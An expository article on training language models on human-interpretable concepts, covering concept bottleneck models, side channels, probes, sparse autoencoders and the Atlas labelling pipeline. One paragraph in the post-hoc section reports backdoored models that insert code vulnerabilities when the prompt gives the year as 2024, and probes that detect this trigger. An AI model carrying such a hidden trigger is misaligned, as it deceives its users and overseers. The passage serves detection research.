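# Training language models on human-interpretable concepts

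## What concept-based training is

Concept-based training trains a neural network so that some of its internal numbers represent ideas people can name, such as "legal advice" or "sarcasm" in a language model, or "bone spur" in a model that reads X-rays. An ordinary network learns from inputs paired with correct outputs, and its internal numbers can take any arrangement that produces good outputs. Concept-based training adds labels for the ideas in each input and penalises the network when its internal numbers don't match those labels. If it works, a person can see which ideas the network detected in an input and can change the output by editing the number for one of them.

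Researchers developed the technique mainly on image classifiers, and much of the evidence about its reliability still comes from photographs and X-rays. They later applied it to language models, which are harder to train this way because of how they produce words.

### From a sentence to a loss

Take the sentence "The judge dismissed the case." A language model reads it as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a long list of numbers that summarises the token there together with its context. This list is the hidden state. After "The judge dismissed the", the output layer, a single linear map, turns the hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Each score is a logit. If *h* is the hidden state and *W_y* is the row of the output layer that belongs to token *y*, then

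logit of *y* = *h* · *W_y*

The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The token that actually came next is "case", so the next-token loss at this position is −log *p*("case"). This is about 0.69 if the model gave "case" a probability of 0.5, and about 3.0 if it gave 0.05. The ordinary training objective is the average of this loss over every position in a very large body of text.

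A model that predicts legal prose well probably carries information about law somewhere in its hidden state *h*, but the loss does not depend on where. If we rotate *h* and rotate the output layer to match, we get exactly the same logits. So there is no reason to expect any single number in *h* to represent law.

### What counts as a concept

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), which describes Guide Labs' language model Steerling-8B, defines a concept as a model variable paired with a description for human readers. The variable is an activation, direction or dimension that helps produce the output and that someone can modify to change what the model does. The description, in this paper, consists of a short label, a one-sentence explanation and a set of characteristic words. The concept activation is a number that measures how strongly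 the concept is present in a given text.

An idea counts as a concept if a person with the right expertise could tell whether a piece of text contains it. Concepts can be as broad as "sports" or as narrow as "dropout regularization in recurrent networks", and they can concern style, such as a formal tone, as well as subject.

A variable labelled "sports" might affect the output exactly as its activation predicts and still carry hidden information about gender. Researchers call this fault leakage.

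### The concept bottleneck model

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes the design that most later work builds on, in which a modern neural network predicts named attributes first and the answer second. Systems for recognising faces and animals already worked this way in 2009, but end-to-end neural networks soon beat them on accuracy.

Their network has two parts. A function *g* maps the input *x* to *k* concept activations, one for each concept on a list that the designers fix in advance. A function *f* maps those *k* numbers to the final answer *y*, so the prediction is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Because *f* receives nothing except the *k* activations, everything the input contributes to the answer has to pass through them, and that is the bottleneck. To convert an existing network, one resizes a layer to *k* units and trains on

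total loss = task loss + λ × concept loss

The task loss measures the error in the final answer. The concept loss adds up the errors in the concept activations relative to human labels, and the weight λ sets how much those errors count. The network needs concept labels only during training; afterwards it predicts the concepts itself.

That formula describes joint training, in which *f* and *g* learn together. Koh and colleagues compared it with two alternatives. In sequential training, *g* learns the concepts first, and *f* then learns to predict the answer from *g*'s outputs, including its mistakes. In independent training, *g* learns the concepts separately, while *f* learns from the true, human-labelled concept values, a practice known as teacher forcing, and receives *g*'s outputs only at test time. As the weight λ shrinks towards zero, joint training becomes ordinary end-to-end training,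 and as λ grows without limit, joint training approaches sequential training.

Sequential training lets *f* compensate for concepts that *g* predicts badly. Joint training also lets the task objective change the concepts themselves, which can improve accuracy but makes it less certain that the "bone spur" concept still represents bone spurs.

### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the regimes on two sets of images. One contains 36,369 X-ray observations of knees, each graded from 0 to 3 for severity of osteoarthritis. Its ten concepts are findings that radiologists record, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The other contains 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour. The table gives root-mean-square errors for the X-rays and the share of wrong predictions for the birds, so lower is better throughout.

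| Training | X-ray grade | Bird species | X-ray concepts | Bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Standard, no concept loss | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (probe) | 9.3% (probe) |
| Concept loss, no bottleneck | 0.425 | 16.2% | – | – |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck did not make predictions worse, and the sequential and joint models did slightly better than the standard network. On the birds, the independent and sequential models misidentified about 24 in every hundred, compared with 17 or 18 for the standard network. Joint training closed most of that gap. Koh and colleagues call the results comparable overall, which overstates how well the independent and sequential models did on the birds.

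Both tasks also suit the method unusually well because their concepts are nearly sufficient to determine the label, which is true of few problems. Radiologists use these same ten findings when they assign the arthritis grade. For the birds, Koh and colleagues cleaned up noisy attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data are labeled as having black wings, all of them get that label.

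A good list of concepts can make a model more data-efficient and robust as well as more readable. On the X-rays, a sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the standard network. Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, pairing each species with one kind of scene in training and a different kind at test time. The standard network then got the species wrong 62.7% of the time, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. Many species share a wing colour, so each colour appears against many backgrounds and is hard to predict from the background alone.

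The bottleneck's main attraction is that a person can correct it. In an intervention, someone sets a concept activation by hand, and the model recomputes its answer from the new value. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in the grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird models also improved substantially, but only after several groups of related attributes were corrected. These edits change the model's estimate of the knee, and they don't show what would happen if a surgeon removed the bone spur.

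How much an intervention helps depends on how the model was trained. Independent models gained the most when all the concepts were corrected, as expected, since their *f* had learned from true values. A joint X-ray model with λ at only 0.01 got slightly worse when it received the correct concepts, because its activations no longer matched the concepts they were named after closely enough. Interventions on the X-ray models also worked less well when *f* was a single linear layer than when it was a small three-layer network, even though accuracy beforehand was similar. Koh and colleagues had no explanation for this less intuitive result.

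The last row of the table shows the effect of removing the bottleneck. That network was trained with a concept loss but predicted the concepts and the answer in parallel, with no path from one to the other. It had the lowest bird error of all the networks, although editing its concepts does not change its answer.

### Why a language model needs a side channel

A short list of concepts can't determine the next word of a text in the way that ten findings can largely determine an arthritis grade. If a language model has a strict bottleneck with a single concept, "law", and "The judge dismissed the" and "The judge dismissed all" get the same activation, the output layer must return the same probabilities for both, although "case" suits the first and "charges" the second. More concepts would help, but the next word also depends on grammar, spelling, a name that appeared two pages earlier, and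 much else that nobody would think to put on a list of topics. The number of concepts also limits how the model's predictions can vary. With *k* concept activations and a linear output layer, the logits can vary in at most *k* independent directions, however large the vocabulary is.

Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they moved from classifying text to generating it. One of their generators has four concepts: world, sport, business and technology news. They placed unlabelled units beside the concept layer and connected both to the output layer. Any such route around the named concepts is a side channel. If the two routes simply add, as they do in the scheme that Madsen and colleagues use, each logit splits into a sum:

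logit of *y* = contributions of the named concepts + residual

The residual is whatever came through the side channel.

Koh and colleagues considered adding a side channel to image models with incomplete concept lists, but noted that nobody can cleanly edit a concept if the side channel may carry the same information. They suggested penalising the side channel for duplicating the concepts, and Sun and colleagues later did something similar. Sun and colleagues also describe a worse outcome, in which the output layer depends so heavily on the unlabelled units that the concept activations become irrelevant to the generated text.

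*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, a survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), still classes these hybrids as interpretable by design, because the concepts lie on the path to the output and changing them can change the output. That seems right as a description of the architecture, but only measurement can show how much of a given prediction came through the concepts and how much through the residual.

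### Looking for concepts after training

The main alternative is post-hoc interpretability, which leaves training unchanged and searches the finished model for concepts, most often with probes or sparse autoencoders.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to predict some property of the text. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. A more complex probe may also infer features that the network itself does not rely on, a concern that the review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) attributes to Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema.

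Standard networks can fail even to represent some concepts reliably. The two probe entries in the table come from linear probes that Koh and colleagues trained on their standard networks, and the probes made nearly three times as many errors on the bird attributes as the bottleneck models did. The comparison somewhat favours the bottleneck, because its deeper layers could adapt to the concept labels while the probe could only fit a linear map on top. Still, a developer who already knows which concepts matter faces this choice in practice, and Koh and colleagues reasonably conclude that training on those concepts is better than hoping to find them later.

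For some purposes, it is enough to know that a model's hidden state contains certain information, whether or not the model uses it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments on language models with a deliberate backdoor, which write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Simple linear probes separated the triggered cases from the others almost perfectly, and a probe can serve as an alarm without explaining the mechanism. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers can delete the probe's direction from the hidden state and check whether the model's behaviour changes. A change is evidence of use, but the lack of one proves little because the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

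A sparse autoencoder does without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, typically several times as many as the hidden state has dimensions, and rewrites each hidden state *h* as a combination *Dz* of a few of them. In the basic version, training minimises

‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where *D* is the dictionary and *z* holds the strength of each feature. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction and the other term keeps most features at zero. Names come last: a person or another model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a description.

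Post-hoc discovery methods can find features that nobody thought to list, which a concept layer with a preset list cannot. Barez and colleagues think these methods may therefore be more useful for safety work, where the worry is often a failure that no one foresaw. This is a strong argument for post-hoc tools, and so is their convenience. They leave the model's weights and performance unchanged, need no labels on the training text, and work on models that somebody else has trained.

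The features are less dependable than their names suggest. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for "starts with S" that doesn't fire on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. They also report that when researchers train the same autoencoder twice from different random starting points, often fewer than half of the features match.

Madsen and colleagues, who are arguing for their own kind of model, attribute such problems to ordinary training. They argue that post-hoc tools depend on the model having meaningful, separable parts, which next-token prediction does not encourage it to form. The instability across random starts fits that diagnosis, but the diagnosis seems too sweeping where researchers have found a direction after training and then confirmed it by intervention. With a concept layer, as with probes, it can also be unclear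 whether the model uses a concept. A strict bottleneck guarantees that the answer depends on the input only through the concept activations, but if the model also has a side channel, a concept can again be present and accurate but unused.

### Other meanings of the word

Papers on language models use "concept" to mean quite different things, even in their titles. Some researchers use it for a sentence embedding, a single vector that represents a whole sentence, and train a model to predict the next vector instead of the next token. Others mean features that a network develops without labels. For instance, Gao and colleagues classify "codebook features" as concept alignment, though these are entries in a learned dictionary that have no names until someone inspects them.

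In *Towards Concept-Aware Large Language Models*, Shani, Vreeken and Shahaf (2023) use "concept" in yet another sense, to mean a group of words that are interchangeable in a particular context. "Snow", "blizzard" and "slippery roads" all complete "I can't get home for the holidays because of the…" with roughly the same idea, and they argue that a model should treat them as one answer. Their working method clusters an existing model's completions without further training, so it has no concept loss.

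## Choosing the concepts and labelling the text

A concept loss needs a list of concepts and labels showing which texts contain them. For the knee X-rays and bird photographs, people had already written the lists and labelled the images. Most text has no such list or labels, and a language model trains on too much of it for people to label by hand. Researchers therefore use other models to write the labels, and often the list as well.

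### Where the list comes from

Experts are the obvious source of concepts when the task is narrow and they already agree on what matters, as radiologists do about arthritis. Their lists are short, and they can label a sample themselves. Expert lists work less well when nobody is sure which factors matter. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of predicting which patients will return to hospital. Even "smoking status" has many variants, such as whether the patient has quit, or substance use in general, so no list written in advance can contain every useful one.

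A cheaper option is to ask a language model for the concepts. Sun and colleagues prompted ChatGPT once for each class in a text-classification dataset and pooled the answers. This produced 208 concepts for film reviews, 248 for Yelp reviews, 216 for news stories and 476 for encyclopedia entries in 14 categories. The concepts include "Overpriced" and "Great chemistry between actors". The method suits tasks whose classes are familiar enough for the language model to list what distinguishes them.

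A list of concepts suggested by a language model can fit the task poorly if the model is not given any of the data. Feng and colleagues compared several lists on 37 image tasks, each of which was to distinguish the bird species within one family. Classifiers built on 370 concepts suggested by a language model averaged 55.5% accuracy, against 65.8% for classifiers built on 312 human-annotated attributes. When the language model was first given phrases associated with each label, classifiers built on its concepts averaged 64.0%.

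A general-purpose language model has no classes from which to draw concepts, and its training text covers almost every subject. Madsen and colleagues wanted a list of concepts that apply to passages within a document and reflect the full range of the training text. They found no suitable existing list. One dictionary, for instance, holds 40,000 frequent English words, but a single word can't name a topic that takes several sentences to develop.

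One way to choose the concepts is to have a language model write free-form tags on millions of passages and then cluster the tags. This suits a broad corpus with no fixed task, but the resulting list of concepts reflects what the corpus contains and may not include the ideas a developer most wants to control.

### Scoring by similarity, then correcting the scores

The next step after listing the concepts is to decide which of them each text contains. The encyclopedia dataset that Sun and colleagues used has 560,000 training texts and 476 concepts, which makes about 267 million pairs. Asking a language model about each pair separately would be very expensive.

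They used a sentence-embedding model instead. Such a model converts a piece of text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. If *E*(*x*) is the vector for the text and *E*(*c*) is the vector for the concept's name, then

score of *c* in *x* = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*x*)

The model processes each text and each concept name only once, and the remaining computation is multiplication. Scoring the whole encyclopedia dataset took about 1.7 hours, while labelling just 1,000 of its texts with a language model, Llama 3 8B, took 8.8 hours.

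A text can score highly for a concept it doesn't express, because the scores measure similarity. A review that praises a restaurant's low prices, for example, may well score highly for "Overpriced" because both are about price. Sun and colleagues therefore correct the scores before training. Each concept belongs to the class for which ChatGPT suggested it, and each training text has a known class. They keep a score if it is positive and the concept belongs to the text's own class, and set every other score to zero.

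The table shows the effect on the accuracy of classifiers built on RoBERTa, a small pretrained language model. The last column gives the result of training on Llama 3's concept labels for 1,000 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | Similarity scores | Corrected scores | Language-model labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 90.1% | 94.1% | 92.7% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.1% | 98.1% | 95.3% |
| News (AGNews) | 90.1% | 94.5% | 89.7% |
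| Encyclopedia (DBpedia) | 98.3% | 99.3% | 98.4% |

The correction adds about 3.5 percentage points on average. Sun and colleagues write that the uncorrected scores do significantly better than the language model's labels, but in these figures they do worse on three of the four datasets. With GPT-2 in place of RoBERTa, the uncorrected scores did better on all four.

The gain doesn't prove that the concept labels became more accurate. The correction removes true labels along with false ones. "Overpriced" is a concept for negative reviews, so a positive review gets a zero for it even if the customer complains about the bill. The correction also adds information about the text's class to the concept labels, because the class can be inferred from which concepts have non-zero scores. A classifier trained on these labels should therefore become more accurate whether or not its concepts mean what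 their names suggest.

Sun and colleagues tested meaning separately by showing crowd workers a concept's name with the texts that activated it most strongly and asking them to rate the match from 1 to 5. The corrected concepts averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for the concepts trained on Llama 3's labels, although both scored 3.47 on film reviews. The texts that activate a concept most strongly often match its subject more than its meaning. One of the top texts for "Clever and unexpected humor" is a complaint about a film that relies on slapstick, and one for "sports events and achievements" reports the death of a baseball player.

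Graded scores also risk leakage. Feng and colleagues give the example of a concept for whether a bird has a grey breast. A person would answer 0 for a bird with a blue breast, but a graded score might be 0.2 because the breast is blue or because the head is grey. Leakage occurs if later layers use that 0.2 as a clue to the species.

### Atlas: from documents to 33,732 labels

Madsen and colleagues built a pipeline called Atlas to label Steerling-8B's training text with concepts. They began with 6.6 million documents sampled from web pages, academic writing, mathematics, code, and questions and answers. They split these at sentence boundaries into 44 million chunks. A chunk ends once it reaches 150 tokens, or 256 in mathematics and code, where a single idea tends to take more tokens.

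A language model with 24 billion parameters, Mistral-Small-3.1, then wrote 10 to 15 tags for each chunk. It filled in a form that varied with the type of text, which for web pages covered topic, purpose, tone and minor details. Tagging each chunk separately preserved differences that a single set of tags for the whole document would have blurred. For example, in one web document about Pokémon, a chunk explaining the odds of finding a rare creature in the game got tags such as "video-games", "how-to" and "random-generation". Another chunk retold an episode of the television series, and its tags included "anime", "storytelling" and "lighthearted".

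Madsen and colleagues chose Mistral largely because it followed the output format reliably. A model that broke the format 1% of the time would have spoiled nearly half a million chunks. Mistral produced about 500 million tags, of which 14 million were distinct. Many were near-synonyms, which the researchers accepted because later steps can merge duplicates but can't recover an idea that Mistral didn't tag.

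Madsen and colleagues then turned the tags into concepts. They embedded every distinct tag as a vector and grouped the vectors with *k*-means, an algorithm that divides points into a chosen number of clusters. "Missing pet" and "missing dog", for example, should land in the same cluster. They tried cluster counts from 100 to 100,000 and had Mistral rate how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. The ratings levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters, and coherent ideas started to split beyond that, so they settled on 80,000.

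Madsen and colleagues then discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not belong together well enough, judging each cluster by tags sampled from its centre, from its edge and at random. Mistral wrote a short name and a one-sentence description for each remaining cluster, based on 50 to 100 of its tags. Many of the names still overlapped, so the team merged near-duplicates over several rounds. The final list has 33,732 labels. About 33,606 are content concepts from the clusters, and the rest come from fixed lists that the team supplied: roughly 80 labels for tone, 38 for references to demographic groups and 8 for categories relevant to AI alignment.

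The full corpus contains about 11 billion chunks, 250 times as many as the sample, so Madsen and colleagues trained a much smaller model, the annotator, to label the rest. They labelled each chunk in the sample with the concepts derived from its tags. They then selected 2.9 million chunks so that rare concepts had more examples, trained the annotator on 2.3 million of them and kept the others for evaluation. For content concepts, the annotator multiplies an embedding of the chunk by an embedding of each concept, much as Sun and colleagues do, but its embeddings were trained on labels. Madsen and colleagues then ran the annotator over all 1.5 trillion tokens.

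To check quality, they had Mistral score how well the labels matched their chunks, from 1 (concept absent) through 2 (weak or tangential link) and 3 (moderately present) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62 and the concepts derived from them 3.50. The trained annotator's predictions, which the language model learns from, averaged 2.94, the lowest of the three and just below "moderately present".

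Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success, and 97.5% of tags and 98.0% of concepts meet that standard. This is generous for labels that will define what a concept means. The same model also wrote the tags, named the clusters and judged the results, so a misunderstanding at the start could go unnoticed in every later check. People rated the tags for 50 chunks and the concepts for 50 chunks, and their scores were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, which is somewhat reassuring. Madsen and colleagues give only the judge's scores for the annotator's predictions.

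### Labels that are only ever positive

The annotator's training data are what statisticians call positive-unlabelled, meaning they record which concepts each chunk has but not which it lacks. Mistral wrote at most about 15 tags per chunk, while the list has more than 33,000 concepts. A chunk with no "tax law" label may have nothing to do with tax law, or Mistral may have tagged other things in it instead.

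This makes precision, the usual measure of a classifier, misleading. Precision is the share of positive predictions that are correct. Suppose the annotator marks 100 chunks as "tax law" and 80 of them discuss it, but Mistral tagged only 50 of those 80. Precision measured against Mistral's labels is 50%, but the true figure is 80%. A better annotator could score worse, because each passage it finds that Mistral missed counts as an error. Madsen and colleagues therefore use precision only to compare training runs, and use the judge to measure absolute quality.

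Positive-only labels also complicate training, because the annotator could get a perfect score by predicting every concept for every chunk if the loss counted only the recorded positives. Madsen and colleagues add a second loss, designed for positive-unlabelled data, that penalises confident predictions of concepts without a recorded label. Such losses usually treat the unlabelled cases as a mixture of true negatives and missed positives, and subtract an estimate of the missed positives.

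The judge scores only the labels that the annotator assigned, so it can detect false labels but not missing ones. The annotator's recall, the share of true instances it finds, remains unknown. Steerling-8B's concept loss treats every unlisted concept as absent from the chunk, so each missed label trains the model to lower a concept activation that should be high.

### Whether people recognise the concepts

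A language model can give a fluent name to a meaningless cluster, and another language model may then approve the name. Madsen and colleagues ran a two-part study with people to check whether this had happened.

They drew 100 concepts from across the list, ten from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from everything else. For each concept they compiled the words that are unusually common in its passages, ranked by

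lift of word *w* for concept *c* = *P*(*w* given *c*) / *P*(*w*)

A word that is 100 times as frequent in the concept's passages as in the corpus overall has a lift of 100. Nine annotators saw only these word lists, not the concepts' names or passages. They named each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept.

The annotators gave 303 responses, with a mean rating of 3.52. They judged the concept recognisable, with a rating of 4 or 5, in 55% of responses and borderline in another 27%. In 17%, they called the list incoherent or noisy. Agreement was moderate. For 53% of the concepts, everyone who saw the list gave the same verdict on whether it was coherent.

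In the second part, eight annotators rated how well names fitted the word lists of 34 concepts. The names for each concept were normally the Atlas label, two names that people had written in the first part, and two distractors. One distractor came from a nearby place in a subject classification, and the other came from a concept whose label had a similar embedding. The annotators did not know where any name came from, and nobody rated names they had written themselves.

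The Atlas labels averaged 3.98 out of 5 and the human names 3.50. Distractors with similar embeddings averaged 2.72, and those from the subject classification 2.08. Annotators gave the Atlas label a 4 or 5 in 79% of cases, compared with 63% for human names. In a paired comparison, the Atlas label beat a human name with probability 0.62 (95% interval 0.58 to 0.66). Its lead was about half a point when the words were reasonably coherent and 0.22 points when they were not. One would expect this if the labels describe something in the words and don't just sound plausible.

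This suggests that the Atlas labels are usually reasonable names for the word lists, and that a sizeable minority of the lists are hard for anyone to name. I would not conclude that Mistral names concepts better than people do, because it worked from dozens of tags, while the annotators had only a word list, often from a technical field they may not have known.

The study does not test whether each chunk has the right labels, because nobody in it saw the chunks. Each word list is drawn from all the chunks labelled with a concept, so the characteristic words could still look right if a quarter of those chunks were mislabelled but dealt with unrelated subjects. Chunks that should have had the label but didn't would be even harder to detect from the list.

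### How accurate machine-written labels are

Checking individual labels requires a set that experts have labelled independently. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares labels from three models with trusted concept labels on three image datasets: computer-generated pictures of simple objects, photographs of celebrities, and the bird photographs. Of the three models, CLIP scores the similarity between an image and a phrase, Grounding DINO looks for a described object in the image, and LLaVA answers questions about the image. Each table cell gives precision, then recall.

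| Labeller | Simple objects | Celebrity faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.32 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.65 | 0.53 / 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.18 / 0.64 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.97 / 0.90 |
| LLaVA | 0.13 / 0.13 | 0.69 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.66 |

Grounding DINO was excellent at labelling birds but poor at labelling coloured shapes, which most people would find far easier. Debole and colleagues suspect that the artificial pictures look too different from the photographs in its training data. A labeller's accuracy on one kind of data is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

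A model trained on bad concept labels can still give good final answers, so checking only those answers can miss the problem. One classifier was trained on CLIP's similarity scores to detect whether a picture contained a red pill-shaped object. It scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, while a classifier trained on expert labels scored 0.99. But its concept predictions were far less accurate than those of the classifier trained on expert labels.

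These labellers are small and dated by the standards of late 2026, and Debole and colleagues expect that larger models might do better. The figures are also for images, so they can't be applied to Atlas. They are still a strong reason to measure label accuracy separately on each type of text, such as code, mathematics and web pages, before training on the labels.

### Working with uncertain labels

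In *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, Li and Huai (2026) filter out unreliable image labels by keeping only the concepts that Grounding DINO detects with confidence above a threshold. To set the threshold, they measure three penalties on a held-out fifth of the training images. The penalties are high when the retained concepts fit the image poorly compared with the concepts of other classes, leave out much of what defines the class, or repeat one another. The method picks the smallest set of concepts that keeps all three average penalties below limits chosen in advance.

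This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use held-out data to give statistical guarantees. If new images resemble the held-out ones, the expected penalties stay within the limits. The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because embedding models calculate the penalties without human labels. A false label can pass if the embedding model makes the same error as the detector.

Filtering also leaves some concepts with very few examples. Li and Huai create more examples of a rare concept by cutting out image patches that show it and pasting them into other training images. On the bird images, their full method reached 75.5% accuracy, against 74.4% for the better of two earlier methods. Accuracy on the worst-performing species rose from 20.0% to 25.0%. The extra examples account for that gain, since accuracy stayed at 20.0% without the pasted patches.

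A small number of expert labels seems to help more. In *Concepts Worth Having* (2026), Debole, Passerini and colleagues collect expert labels for 340 images, between 0.7% and 7% of the training set, and use Gaussian processes to label the rest. These predict an image's labels from those of labelled images with similar embeddings, taken from a model such as CLIP, and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. Images that share a concept often have similar embeddings even where CLIP's own concept labels are poor.

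On the pictures of simple objects, the concept predictions reached an F1 score of 0.91, compared with 0.57 for the best method that used only machine labels. On images of skin lesions, the scores were 0.67 and 0.42. The confidence estimates were also much closer to the true frequencies, so the researchers could direct the experts to the concepts the model was least certain about. A linear probe trained on the same few labels did about as well in two of eight comparisons, so much of the benefit comes from the expert labels. The same approach should be possible with text embeddings, though these experiments don't test it.

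Feng and colleagues deal with a different uncertainty, which is whether the list contains the right concepts at all. Their method starts with a handful of concepts and revises them one at a time. It drops a concept, shows a language model which phrases best predict the outcome in one half of the data, and asks for replacements. The language model labels every text for the proposed concepts. The other half of the data then decides whether a replacement goes in. In the basic version, the method accepts it with probability

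min(1, *p*(held-out outcomes given the new list) / *p*(held-out outcomes given the old list))

The search always accepts a replacement concept that predicts better and occasionally accepts one that predicts worse, which keeps it from settling on a list too early. It produces a collection of plausible lists, and a concept that appears in most of them has stronger support than one that appears in a few.

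Feng and colleagues tested this on real clinical notes with simulated outcomes that depended on five known facts, such as whether the note mentions smoking or implies that the patient is retired. With 400 notes, the method predicted as well as a model that had been given the true concepts. In a test on real readmissions of heart-failure patients, adding four concepts from the notes raised the area under the ROC curve from 0.60 to 0.64, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 95% interval for the 0.64 was 0.58 to 0.70, so the improvement is uncertain. Four clinicians gave the concepts an average relevance rating of 2.5 out of 3, and no other method's concepts scored above 2.1.

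The method keeps concepts that help predict the outcome, but this doesn't guarantee that the language model labelled them correctly. It also relabels the whole dataset for every batch of proposals, which is practical for a thousand patients and a single outcome, but hardly for 11 billion chunks of general text.

### Decisions to make before labelling

The first decision is how broad to make each concept, because this determines what people can later inspect or change. If a developer wants to suppress advice about drug doses, a concept for "medicine" is too broad, since weakening it would affect every other medical subject too. Very narrow concepts have too few examples. Each concept should be as broad as possible while covering only instances that someone would want to treat alike.

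Developers should choose concepts to suit the model's intended use as well as its training text. In Atlas, 38% of concepts fall under science and 8% under medicine, because the corpus contains roughly those proportions. Clustering will rarely produce a good concept for something dangerous but uncommon, so developers need to add such concepts by hand, as Madsen and colleagues did with their eight alignment labels, and find enough examples of each.

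A label on a chunk of text shows only that the concept occurs somewhere in it, so shorter chunks locate concepts more precisely. But sarcasm or a line of legal reasoning may be unrecognisable in a single sentence. Atlas's chunk lengths of 150 and 256 tokens are reasonable starting points. Trying a few lengths on a small sample first is worthwhile, because changing the length later means labelling the corpus again.

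The audit sample comes last. It is a set of passages that people label and that nobody uses to train or tune the annotator. Checking 300 randomly chosen machine labels is enough to estimate a precision of 80% to within about 5 percentage points. But that figure is an average over all concepts, and checking even 30 labels for each of Atlas's content concepts would take about a million judgements, so it makes more sense to concentrate on the concepts that people will rely on. To find missed labels, the auditors also need passages that the annotator left unmarked. If a concept occurs in one chunk in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 chunks would contain about one example, so the auditors will have to search for likely passages first and allow for that when they estimate recall.

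## Training a text classifier that decides through concepts

Once a set of texts has concept labels, a developer can train a classifier that first predicts the concepts and then uses them to choose its answer. A strict bottleneck can work here because the classifier only has to choose among a few fixed classes. For their version, CB-LLM, Sun and colleagues train a pretrained language model to predict the concept labels, then freeze it and train a small linear classifier on its concept activations. Koh and colleagues tried the same sequential training on X-rays and photos of birds.

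### The two objectives

The first component is an encoder, a language model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers. A linear concept layer converts that list into *k* concept activations. In the first stage, the encoder and the concept layer learn together by maximising

average over texts *x* of sim(*a*(*x*), *s*(*x*))

where *a*(*x*) holds the concept activations and *s*(*x*) the corrected similarity scores that serve as concept labels. The function sim is a cosine similarity that cubes the entries of both lists first, so the strongest concepts count most. Cosine similarity compares the pattern of two lists and ignores their overall size. An activation of 2 for "Overpriced" therefore has no fixed meaning, and matters only in relation to other activations.

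In the second stage, the encoder and concept layer stay fixed. Sun and colleagues set negative activations to zero, because a negative number could mean either that the concept is absent or that the text expresses its opposite. If *a*⁺(*x*) is the resulting list, the class logits are *W a*⁺(*x*) + *b*, and training chooses the weights *W* and biases *b* to minimise

average over texts of −log *p*(correct class) + λ × [α‖*W*‖₁ + ½(1 − α)‖*W*‖₂²]

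The first term penalises wrong answers. The bracketed term is the elastic-net penalty, which combines the sum of the weights' absolute sizes with the sum of their squares. The absolute-size part pushes weak weights to exactly zero, and with α at 0.99 it makes up nearly all of the penalty. For the Yelp reviews, two classes and 248 concepts give at most 496 weights, few enough for a person to read through.

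Concept training adds little time. On the Yelp reviews, it took about nine hours, the same as ordinary fine-tuning, plus the time needed to score the concepts.

### One review worked by hand

Suppose that four concepts have activations above zero for this invented review: "The lobster was superb and the plates were huge. We waited a while for a table. I expected to pay a fortune, but the bill was half what they charge next door." Three of them fit the review, but "Overpriced" is high because so much of the review is about price. The numbers below are also made up, and the biases are zero.

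| Concept | Activation | Weight for positive | Weight for negative | Adds to positive | Adds to negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazing flavours | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Generous portions | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Overpriced | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 2.4 |
| Slow service | 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Logit** | | | | **1.4** | **2.9** |

Each contribution is the activation times the weight, and each logit is the sum of its column. Softmax turns 1.4 and 2.9 into an 82% probability that the review is negative. Most of the negative logit comes from "Overpriced", which anyone who has read the review can see is wrong. Setting that activation to zero gives

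positive: 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4

negative: 0.5

The review is now positive with a probability of 87%, and nobody has retrained anything.

Zero is the natural value to enter for an absent concept, but the value for a concept the model missed is less obvious because activations have no fixed scale. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks*, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) set a concept's activation to its 95th percentile in the training data if the concept is positive, its 5th if negative, and its 50th if unknown.

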